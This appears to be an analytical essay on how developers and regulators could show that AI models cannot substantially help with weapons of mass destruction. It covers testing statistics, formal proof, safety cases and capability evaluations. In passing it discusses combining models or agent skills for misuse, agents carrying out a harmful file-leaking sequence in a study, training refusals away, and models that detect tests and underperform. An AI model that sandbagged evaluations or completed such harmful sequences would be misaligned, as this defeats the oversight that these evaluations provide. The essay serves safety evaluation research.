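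cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Neither agent can reach f alone, but together they can. Spera calls the example intentionally minimal and acknowledges that the basic mathematical observation is old. In practice, the observation means that checking every component separately gives no formal guarantee about the combination.

Spera also looked at 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often weapons-relevant abilities combine this way. The proof also assumes a complete list of capabilities and rules, which nobody has for a general-purpose model.

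When a group can combine models, it is hard to say which one is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a group has a 1% chance of success with neither of two models, 1% with either one alone and 10% with both. If model A is released first, its uplift is zero. When model B is released, its uplift is nine percentage points, because the group already has A. But A's uplift is now also nine points, compared with what the group could do with B alone. A's uplift can therefore rise after its developer has tested it honestly, even if the developer changes nothing.

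*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested pairs of models on misuse tasks unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. On one type of task, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% or less for either model alone, according to an AI grader. The stronger model had the skill and was "safe" only in that it refused, while the weaker one was willing but lacked the skill. The experiment is therefore not an example of two unable models succeeding together, though people might cite it as one.

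*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies Spera's result to add-on skills for AI agents. One skill might read files and another send data over a network, and an agent with both is able to leak the files even if it refuses to. In tests of nine models, some carried out the whole harmful sequence and others refused almost everything. Compliance was highest, at 17 out of 18, when the agent had no add-on skills, so compliance depended more on the underlying model than on the particular pair of skills.

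No developer can test its model alongside every other system, particularly those that don't exist yet. A developer can list the systems it included and repeat the tests when important new ones appear. Jones and colleagues recommend continuing such tests for as long as a model is in use, since any new release could create a new risk. This advice is reasonable for a hosted model, because its developer can act on the results.

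### A published model

Goemans and colleagues think a safety case for an open model may need more foresight because a developer can't recall published weights.

The expiry date that Buhl and colleagues propose for safety cases is much less useful for a model whose weights have been published. When the safety case for a hosted model expires, the developer can write a new one, add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of a published model might find that the old safety case no longer holds, but can't recall the copies. The original claim has to remain true for as long as people might use the weights, including with tools that nobody has invented yet.

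A weak enough model could probably meet this standard. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They still want developers to show that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task, because later improvements in the surrounding software are hard to rule out. This safety margin has to be larger for a published model, which its developer cannot withdraw.

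### Refusal as evidence of inability

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to build a taxonomy of safety cases. One category is the claim that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited. They call such a claim "intrinsic" if it depends on the model's own inability or refusal behaviour, and control-based if it depends on outside restrictions. A refusal learned in training is therefore intrinsic, while one produced by a filter around the model is control-based.

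The taxonomy sensibly classifies protections by where they are located. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it remains when someone copies the model, whereas a filter on the company's servers does not. The taxonomy is meant to be descriptive, and its categories can overlap.

In the example of an intrinsic argument, the claim is that a system can't cause serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the evidence is that safety training "enforces refusal to generate disallowed instructions across tested scenarios". The claim belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder, but the evidence belongs on the top one. Lee and colleagues list this type of argument as deductive, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model could refuse in every tested scenario and still give detailed help after someone had trained the refusals away.

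The example confuses refusing with being unable. The confusion would matter most for an open-weight model, where a regulator might read "regardless of how it is modified" and approve the release because of a protection that users can remove. For a hosted model, the same evidence could support the narrower claim that the model reliably refuses certain requests under the conditions tested. Showing that the model lacks the capability would require results from a version without refusal training.

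The distinction between inability and refusal would matter less if a developer could train refusals so deeply that removing them took as many resources as teaching the skill to a model that had never had it. For someone who wanted to misuse the weights, the refusing model would then be no more useful than one without the skill. To show this, the developer would have to measure the resources needed to remove the refusals, not just how often the model refused.

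## What it would take to show an inability

A tester can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it once. Showing an inability is harder because the tester has to rule out success with every prompt, tool, document and budget that the claim covers, and nobody can try them all.

A run of failures may look the same whether or not the model is capable. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer only once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts will see nothing 99% of the time, and would always see nothing from a model that can't give the answer, so a run of failures hardly helps to tell the two models apart. Getting the dangerous answer is much more informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a dangerous answer which testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, where ε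 is the chance of a false alarm. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

The asymmetry is less sharp for uplift, which is the difference between the probability of success with the model and the probability without it. One correct answer proves that a model can give that answer, but one novice's success with a model doesn't prove that the model's uplift is above a regulator's limit, because the novice might have succeeded without it.

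Exhaustive testing is impossible, so a regulator has to accept a substitute. The main candidates are a statistical bound, a formal proof and a safety case.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with the same unknown probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen only failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

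(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an AI system fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt is about 3/n, by the rule of three. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1%. A bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 failed attempts, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

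Medicine has the same problem with complications that nobody has seen yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a rate of 5%.

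A clean test result is stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's figures, a model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model that gave harmful answers once in 10,000 times would pass 95% of the time. Kaur therefore defends such benchmarks for common harms and rejects them for rare ones. Kaur does not say whether weapons assistance is common or rare, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

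The number of prompts may also exaggerate the number of independent attempts. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on the first will probably fail on the rest. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts then count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles, from 0.57% to 1.1%. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last reply, has run one trial.

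Testing many skills at once also makes it more likely that testers will miss some the model has. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 100 dangerous tasks 1% of the time, and testers try each task 300 times. By chance, they will see no successes on about five of the tasks. A report that listed those five as things the model can't do would be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes similar problems in reliability engineering, where engineers monitor many possible types of failure and often see none of a given type.

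### When an attacker chooses the question

The rule of three assumes that later attempts will resemble the ones in the test. This is roughly true of surgery, but people who want to misuse a model search for requests that will get dangerous help. Suppose there are a million ways to word a request, and only one gets dangerous help. Testers who try 3,000 at random have a 0.3% chance of finding it. They will probably find nothing and report an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of dangerous help, which is correct for requests chosen at random. But someone who finds the wording that works will succeed every time, and can share it with others.

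Kaur shows that, in general, a test that finds no harm on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the harm under another, even if the tester adds more prompts from the first. Setting a limit requires an assumption that links the two distributions.

An attacker who looks for better ways to use a model is sampling from a different distribution from the tester's, even when the model has no safeguards to get around. Such a model may fail when the user asks for everything at once and succeed when the user supplies the right paper and splits up the task. Testers don't know in advance that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, so they can't assume that an attacker would find nothing.

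A better approach is to have skilled people search for the capability and to measure how good they are at finding it. Suppose a red team draws out a capability in 90% of its campaigns against a model known to have it, and reports finding it in 10% of campaigns against an acceptably safe model. A campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely with the safe model (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Three independent campaigns that find nothing would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 9³ = 729. With these invented rates, Kaur calculates that one campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of one in a thousand.

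Almost no laboratory reports such a success rate, according to Kaur, although many build the reference models they would need to measure it. The rate would overstate the team's chance of finding the capability if the model under test detects the test and underperforms while the reference model does not. Three campaigns are also not independent if all three teams are unaware of the same technique.

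The asymmetry remains even for someone who has full access to a model and cares about only one prompt. Language models write an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the possible answers form a branching tree. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a search towards branches that are likely to be harmful and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The total is a proved lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, because unexplored branches can only add to it.

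An upper bound as rigorous as the lower bound would have to account for nearly all of the remaining tree of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Nazeri and colleagues therefore use random sampling for their upper bounds, which hold only at a chosen level of confidence. Both kinds of bound also depend on a classifier or a human judge to decide which answers are harmful.

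### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced these limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

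Testing can't confirm a rate that low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, appeared the same year and considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

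Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record says about the future. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the software run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run for another million is about 0.1%. To conclude from the same test that the software will probably run for a million hours, the engineer must start with almost the same belief.

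If a tester watches a model fail a few hundred times and concludes that its chance of success is below one in a million, nearly all of the tester's confidence comes from something other than those failures, such as a belief that models of this size don't have such skills. That belief may well be right, but it needs its own evidence.

Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less, because common faults tend to show up early and the ones that remain are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a model after every dangerous answer should expect similar diminishing returns, and the retraining may also introduce new faults.

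AI models are much quicker to test than aircraft, so the comparison is less discouraging. A developer could probably put three million short questions to a model. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and said that cheaper computing had already made much longer simulated tests feasible. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that once running the test is no longer the bottleneck, the doubts shift to whether the test set-up is sound and whether whatever judges the answers can be trusted.

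Judging answers to weapons questions takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs ten minutes to assess each answer, three million answers take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses one dangerous answer in twenty, the result will be less accurate. Nobody can safely or legally run even one test of the outcome that matters, which is whether a person could make and use a weapon.

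The risk targets are also extremely low. In their illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from a track record alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer therefore has to use other evidence to argue that a system meets the target.

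### The case for formal proof

A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even, because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) for any whole numbers a and b. Programmers use the same kind of reasoning to prove that a piece of software will never do certain things, whatever input it receives, including input chosen by an attacker.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that only proof can ensure that powerful AI is safe, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Proofs may be hard to find but are easy to check, so people could let an untrusted AI search for a proof and then verify the result themselves. The paper cites a complete proof checker of only 300 lines of code. It argues that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never invents bioweapons must impose that requirement and never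 run a version that doesn't provably meet it.

They don't expect anyone to prove such things about today's language models, whose inner workings they call too messy to verify easily. They propose that AI discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with a proof. Hardware would run only such code, and DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety. Much of the protection would come from machines that block dangerous actions. That might be an excellent safeguard, but it wouldn't make the software inherently incapable, because the software would keep its abilities on unprotected hardware.

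Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is necessary for safety. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof for any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reason, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This seems right for a precisely stated property, but the theorem doesn't apply to one that nobody has managed to state, and it doesn't guarantee that a proof is short enough for anyone to find.

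*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a more flexible form of the idea, in which the guarantee can bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. In this approach, a guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

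The case against relying on tests is partly historical. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridge example is encouraging, but civil engineers had the advantage of knowing exactly which failures they wanted to prevent.

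### The missing specification

The most serious objection to a proof about weapons assistance is that nobody can write down the statement to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They say that formalising the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. One could instead require that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. The word "harm" also has borderline cases.

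Uplift is at least as hard to formalise. Besides the actor's resources and the baseline, a specification would have to define how well the actor follows instructions and which steps of the project would otherwise fail. Most of these are facts about a person the developer has never met. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for people by including a set of possible behaviours in the world model and proving safety for each. For weapons assistance, that set would include an expert who lacks only one fact, so the proof would probably fail for any AI system that answers scientific questions.

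A developer can replace the vague property with a precise proxy, such as "The model never outputs any sentence on this list." This is easy to prove with a filter, but it offers almost no protection because the model can express the same information in other words. Better proxies are possible for narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification for an automated medical research system could limit how harmful the molecules it identifies may be. That limit would still depend on a model of toxicity, which could be wrong about an unfamiliar molecule.

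An error in the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about aircraft software in 1993, noting that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which the real product may not match. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof about a real advanced system is feasible and adds that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant.

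Finding proofs has become much easier since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro reported that AI could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one mathematical library. By 2026, AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of long-standing open problems.

Before anyone, even an AI that can prove almost anything, can prove that a model gives no substantial help with a biological weapon, someone has to turn that claim into mathematics. The translation requires judgements about people and laboratories that no proof checker can verify. Fermat's last theorem, by contrast, was hard to prove but easy to state. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing verified code and proving it correct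 to be the two really hard steps, and wanted humans to keep control of the specification, but for weapons assistance the specification now looks like the harder part.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics go further and argue that a proof is impossible in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. Under this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way.

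A perfect checker for whether a program ever prints a forbidden text is impossible, because it could also be used to tell whether any program P eventually stops. A new program could run P silently and then print the forbidden text. It would print the text exactly when P stops, so checking the new program would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

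Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied this to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They argued that perfectly filtering text by its meaning can be an undecidable problem, because a model can write programs and instructions, and no general procedure can determine what every program or set of instructions would do.

These results rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular program. Programmers have proved properties of an entire operating system kernel, seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro say it took an enormous effort. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every text it can't confirm is harmless, but it would then block many harmless texts.

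Rice's theorem doesn't cover a fixed language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and answers, because such a model has finitely many inputs and outputs. Someone could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to check in practice, and someone would still have to define which outputs count as assistance. An agent that can write and run its own programs is closer to the general case, although real computers have finite memory too. Undecidability is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a perfect general-purpose filter, but it doesn't rule out proving a useful property of a restricted system.

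### Systems with bounded outputs

An inability is easy to prove when a designer restricts a system's possible outputs, as in a chess engine. A move consists of a starting square and a different finishing square, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, plus the choice of piece when a pawn reaches the last row. A programmer can prove that the software prints only legal moves without understanding how the engine chooses between them, so nothing a user types can make it produce a paragraph about chemistry.

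Engineers have used this approach deliberately. *Design for validation*, a paper on flight-critical electronics, proposes designing a system so that engineers can rigorously validate it, rather than looking for a way to validate it after it is built. Russell has much the same idea in preferring to design AI to be safe over trying to make an existing system safe.

Some AI products could work like this. A medical assistant that only chooses among 500 prewritten answers can't give one that its reviewers haven't read. A tool that labels a tissue image as healthy or diseased has only two possible outputs. But this restriction removes most of what people value in a general-purpose model, the ability to respond to requests nobody anticipated. The restriction also has to remain in place after release. If the developer publishes the weights of the language model that chooses among the 500 answers,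 anyone can run the model without the restriction and let it write freely, so the proof applies to the product but not to the model.

### Safety cases and justified confidence

A safety case more modestly tries to justify a stated level of confidence that the risk is low enough, using whatever evidence is available. Britain has used safety cases in nuclear regulation since 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument and a scope within which the argument holds. A reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

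Buhl and colleagues' sketch for an AI system uses an inability argument. It divides the claim that the system can't cause a catastrophe into claims that it doesn't cross particular capability limits. Experts help set the limits, and the evidence includes test results, reports from outside red teams and a forecast of how much better the system might perform with later improvements. Buhl and colleagues don't claim this sketch would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

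How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur derives a simple rule. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the initial odds that the model is unsafe are O, the evidence has to lower those odds by a factor of at least L × O. With even odds and a mistake 100 times as bad as a delay, the factor is 100. About 9,200 fixed prompts with no harmful response would supply it if the unsafe model produces the harm at a rate of one in a thousand and the safer model at half that rate. Three campaigns by the hypothetical red team above would also supply it. If a mistake is a million times as bad as a delay, seven such campaigns are needed, and the assumption that they are independent then matters far more than the arithmetic.

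Confidence in the argument itself often matters more than the number it produces. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in ten million per year. A reviewer is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if it isn't. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or a hundred times the developer's figure. Further tests that lower the first number to one in a billion would make almost no difference. The developer would do better to find out why the argument might be wrong.

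In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini said they would now put more emphasis on this kind of doubt. They also distinguished evidence that software fails rarely from evidence that it has no faults. The second kind of evidence suits claims of inability. A developer may be unable to measure a one-in-a-million success rate, but might have good reasons to think that a small model trained on little science lacks the skill altogether. The reviewer can then ask how likely it is that the model lacks the skill, and how bad things would be if it doesn't.

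Some safety engineers criticize how AI developers argue that their systems are safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases tend to rely on the developer not having found a problem at release. In aerospace, they say, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the safety case. They want AI developers to start earlier, for instance by changing a model's training to limit its CBRN capabilities, and to keep the case up to date until they retire the system.

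They also criticise the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues for placing evidence directly under a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no argument to connect the two. That argument is what an inability claim most needs. Concluding that a model can't do something because it failed the tests requires an explanation of why those tests would have exposed the capability if the model had it.

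Unlike a proof, a safety case can be bad and still look convincing. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Reviewers who know the science and don't answer to the developer are probably the best protection, but Buhl and colleagues say developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review such cases.

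### Which standard each demand needs

The public demands for proof use similar language but require different things.

| Demand | What it asks for | Standard it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The Beijing statement | A convincing demonstration that the system won't substantially help | A safety case |
| Russell's Senate statement | Proof of the kind that regulators require for reactors and medicines | A safety case with calculated probabilities and open assumptions |
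| *Affirmative safety* | Risk below a level that the regulator sets | A safety case with a numerical estimate |
| World Economic Forum | High-confidence guarantees | A safety case, or a formal proof where a precise specification exists |
| The OECD post | Good behaviour for essentially every input | A formal proof, or outputs bounded by design |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | No powerful system runs without proof of compliance | A formal proof |

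A statistical bound alone would not meet any of these demands. The OECD post explicitly calls such bounds insufficient, and the others concern harm in the world, which a count of failed test questions doesn't measure. A bound is still useful evidence in a safety case, provided the developer reports what the testers tried, how many attempts were independent, and how often the same method detects the capability in a model that has it.

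The two demands for formal proof can be met for a chess engine or a system that chooses from a fixed list of answers. For a general-purpose language model, they require a specification of what counts as weapons assistance, which nobody has written. A regulator who enforced them literally would therefore ban such models without testing them.

Most of the demands concern what a system does, so a developer could also meet them with reliable safeguards. A developer who argues that the system is incapable has to make that case with the safeguards removed.

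## The argument from capability evaluations, premise by premise

A developer who says that a model failed its weapons tests and is therefore safe to release is making an argument, though few developers write it out. According to the AI Security Institute, anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe makes this argument implicitly. The institute worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to make it explicit, and Goemans and colleagues published the result in 2024 as a template for cyberattacks. The institute thinks the approach should work well for other risks too. Adapted to weapons of mass destruction, it runs as follows:

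1. The developer has identified the routes by which the system could give someone substantial help with a weapon.
2. The proxy tasks cover those routes, so a system that could give the help would succeed at the tasks.
3. The testers drew out at least as much of the system's ability as an attacker could.
4. The system failed the tasks.
5. Therefore, the system lacks the capability to give substantial help.

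The template breaks a broad claim about risk into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Alongside the main steps, Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are reasons a step might fail even when the evidence looks good. They assume a few claims without evidence, including that testers underestimate a system only if they make too little effort or the system deliberately underperforms.

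The template treats every claim as either true or false, though its creators suggest adding probabilities in later versions. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the four premises and regards them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To be 99% sure of all four, the reviewer would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. If a premise is false, the system might still be harmless, but the tests wouldn't be a good reason to believe it.

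Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list much the same assumptions in *Declare and Justify*, but they are more sceptical and think developers can't currently justify many of them well. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, outside experts to review the defence, and development to stop if it is inadequate. Much of their pessimism concerns AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes. They are less pessimistic about people misusing AI, the relevant case for weapons assistance.

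### The routes to harm

In the template, a route to harm consists of an attacker, a method and a target. For weapons assistance, the equivalent might be a person with certain skills and resources, a class of weapon and a stage of the work where the system could help. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the routes that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous on the others.

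The argument works only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. That isn't a safe assumption, because language models' abilities are so uneven. A model might be no help with laboratory work that any technician can do, yet be very good at comparing a thousand papers, which would take a person too long.

The list of routes doesn't have to include every possible one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say a developer may be able to defend this premise for misuse, as long as the testers are rightly confident of finding every route that malicious actors would find. A route does no harm until somebody thinks of it, but the model itself might suggest one. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that can spot biological threats people have missed. An attacker could learn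 of such a threat just by asking the model for ideas.

The template relies on monitoring rather than tests for new kinds of attack. The developer watches for them after release, revises the safety case if any appear, and keeps a procedure for taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm might come faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. I expect this approach to work less well for weapons of mass destruction than for cyberattacks.

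Criminals attack computers every day, so a new method of attack will probably show up in small incidents first, while a weapons project might go undetected until it succeeds.

Some attack methods, most clearly those involving nuclear weapons, are also secret for national security reasons, so a company's list may leave them out. The template recommends working with government agencies that know about them.

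A list can also omit a way of helping. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expert, but that it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially increase the team's chance of success. Testing only whether the model could replace an expert might have missed this.

### The proxy tasks

Nobody can test a system on the dangerous task itself, so testers use safer proxy tasks. Cybersecurity has unusually good ones. Most are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system has to find a string of characters on a practice computer. These exercises require real hacking skills, and a program can check the answer. Biology has no proxies this convenient. Testers can ask questions about virology or set a harmless design problem, but these leave out the laboratory work, and someone has to judge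 whether a written plan would succeed.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, the premise requires that success at the proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous task, so that a system which fails the first must also fail the second. The template defines a proxy task more loosely, as one on which performance is correlated with the dangerous capability. But it also counts the chosen tasks as adequate only if failing them implies that the route to harm is of no concern. A correlation alone doesn't guarantee this, because it allows exceptions. If 95% of the systems that fail a virology exam can't give substantial help, a developer who relies on the exam alone will be wrong about the other 5%.

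Evaluators can choose proxy tasks that are much easier than the dangerous one. If a system fails them, that is a good argument that it can't complete the whole project alone, since it can't do even the easy parts. It is a much weaker argument that the system can't assist someone, because the person can do the easy parts.

Goemans and colleagues warn that interaction effects can make combined test scores misleading. For assistance, the most important form of this problem is probably that a person and a model can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a project has two steps. A person succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 5% of the time, so alone they complete the project 4.5% of the time. A model succeeds at the first step 5% of the time and at the second 50% of the time, so alone it completes the project 2.5% of the time. Neither looks dangerous, and the model's average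 score on the two steps is only 27.5%. But if the person does the first step and the model does the second, they complete the project 45% of the time.

Models can also learn new skills during a conversation from material in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a system is partly competent at several components of a dangerous task, testers can't easily predict whether it could learn the rest this way.

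Testers also have to decide which score counts as a failure. Goemans and colleagues want to base this on human performance. Testers would measure how well non-experts and junior professionals do with only an internet search, then check whether the system raises the non-experts to the professionals' level. Volunteers for such experiments may be less determined than real attackers, and Goemans and colleagues say that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability argument less credible.

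They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly. Outside experts can check the choice, and a developer could make it more credible by committing to the tasks before training the model.

Sometimes a proxy is poor for more innocent reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it planned to drop one of its automated biology tests from future system cards because it increasingly doubted that the results indicated whether the model's designs would work. The automatic grader could reject valid approaches and accept ones that would fail. Scores on such a test are therefore weak evidence of either inability or danger.

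### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A system's success at a task gives a lower bound on its capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have found the best way to use the system. The difference between what testers get from a system and what it could do is called the elicitation gap.

Their main example is from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and guides it through a task. The model now exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt and all of them with several. A developer who had used the 5% score to argue that the model lacked the skill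 would have been badly wrong.

The example is better evidence against relying on a benchmark score than against thorough testing, because testers trying to find the model's limit might have built better scaffolding themselves. It is also old for this field. Barnett and Thiergart thought future systems might depend less on scaffolding because developers would train them to work as agents, but they called this prediction very uncertain.

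Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed search can't prove that a capability is absent. But it can still be good evidence of absence if the same testers reliably find the capability in models known to have it. They say only that a failed evaluation isn't strong evidence "on its own", so they don't rule out this kind of support.

The template includes a rule for when testers can stop trying to raise a model's scores. For the most demanding cases, they should keep improving their prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further work brings diminishing returns, and ideally until no known approach would predictably give a large improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the testers' report and transcripts of individual runs. The rule is sensible, but it covers only known approaches. Scores may level off because the model is near its limit or because the testers haven't thought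 of a better method.

### Testers against attackers

Testers assessing the risk of misuse don't need to find everything a system can do, because attackers can use only the abilities they manage to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this. They say evaluations could in principle assess this risk if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they think current evaluations don't meet this condition.

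Let T be the best performance the testers get, A the best an attacker could get, and D the level at which help becomes substantial. The argument needs

A ≤ T < D

The system's true limit doesn't appear. If the testers aren't sure they are better than the attackers, they can allow a margin m for what they might have missed:

A ≤ T + m < D

Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, which have the same effect. If D is 70 and T is 40 on a 100-point scale, a margin of 20 would be acceptable. That margin would have been far too small for the 2024 benchmark, where new scaffolding raised the score by 66 points.

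This version of the argument shows only that certain attackers couldn't get substantial help from the system, even though the system might still be able to give it. That may well satisfy a regulator if the developer has described the attackers honestly.

Testers at an AI company can use a helpful-only model and fine-tune it to bring out a dangerous skill, while the public may have only monitored access to a model that refuses. These advantages are probably enough to outdo an amateur with little money. A state is much harder to outdo because it may have its own specialists and private fine-tuning data that the testers have never seen. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more capability to users who had more expertise and put more work into elicitation. Testers who stand in for an expert attacker therefore need to be experts too.

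Publishing the weights removes most of these advantages because everyone gets the same access. Barnett and Thiergart write that this puts attackers on "essentially the same footing as the evaluators". Attackers may even end up ahead, because the evaluators have to finish before the release, while attackers can continue for years.

Theft has the same effect, so a safety case that assumes only the testers can fine-tune the model also assumes that nobody will steal the weights. An inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards, but this assumption makes it depend on the developer's security. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not believe that such states were prioritising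 this.

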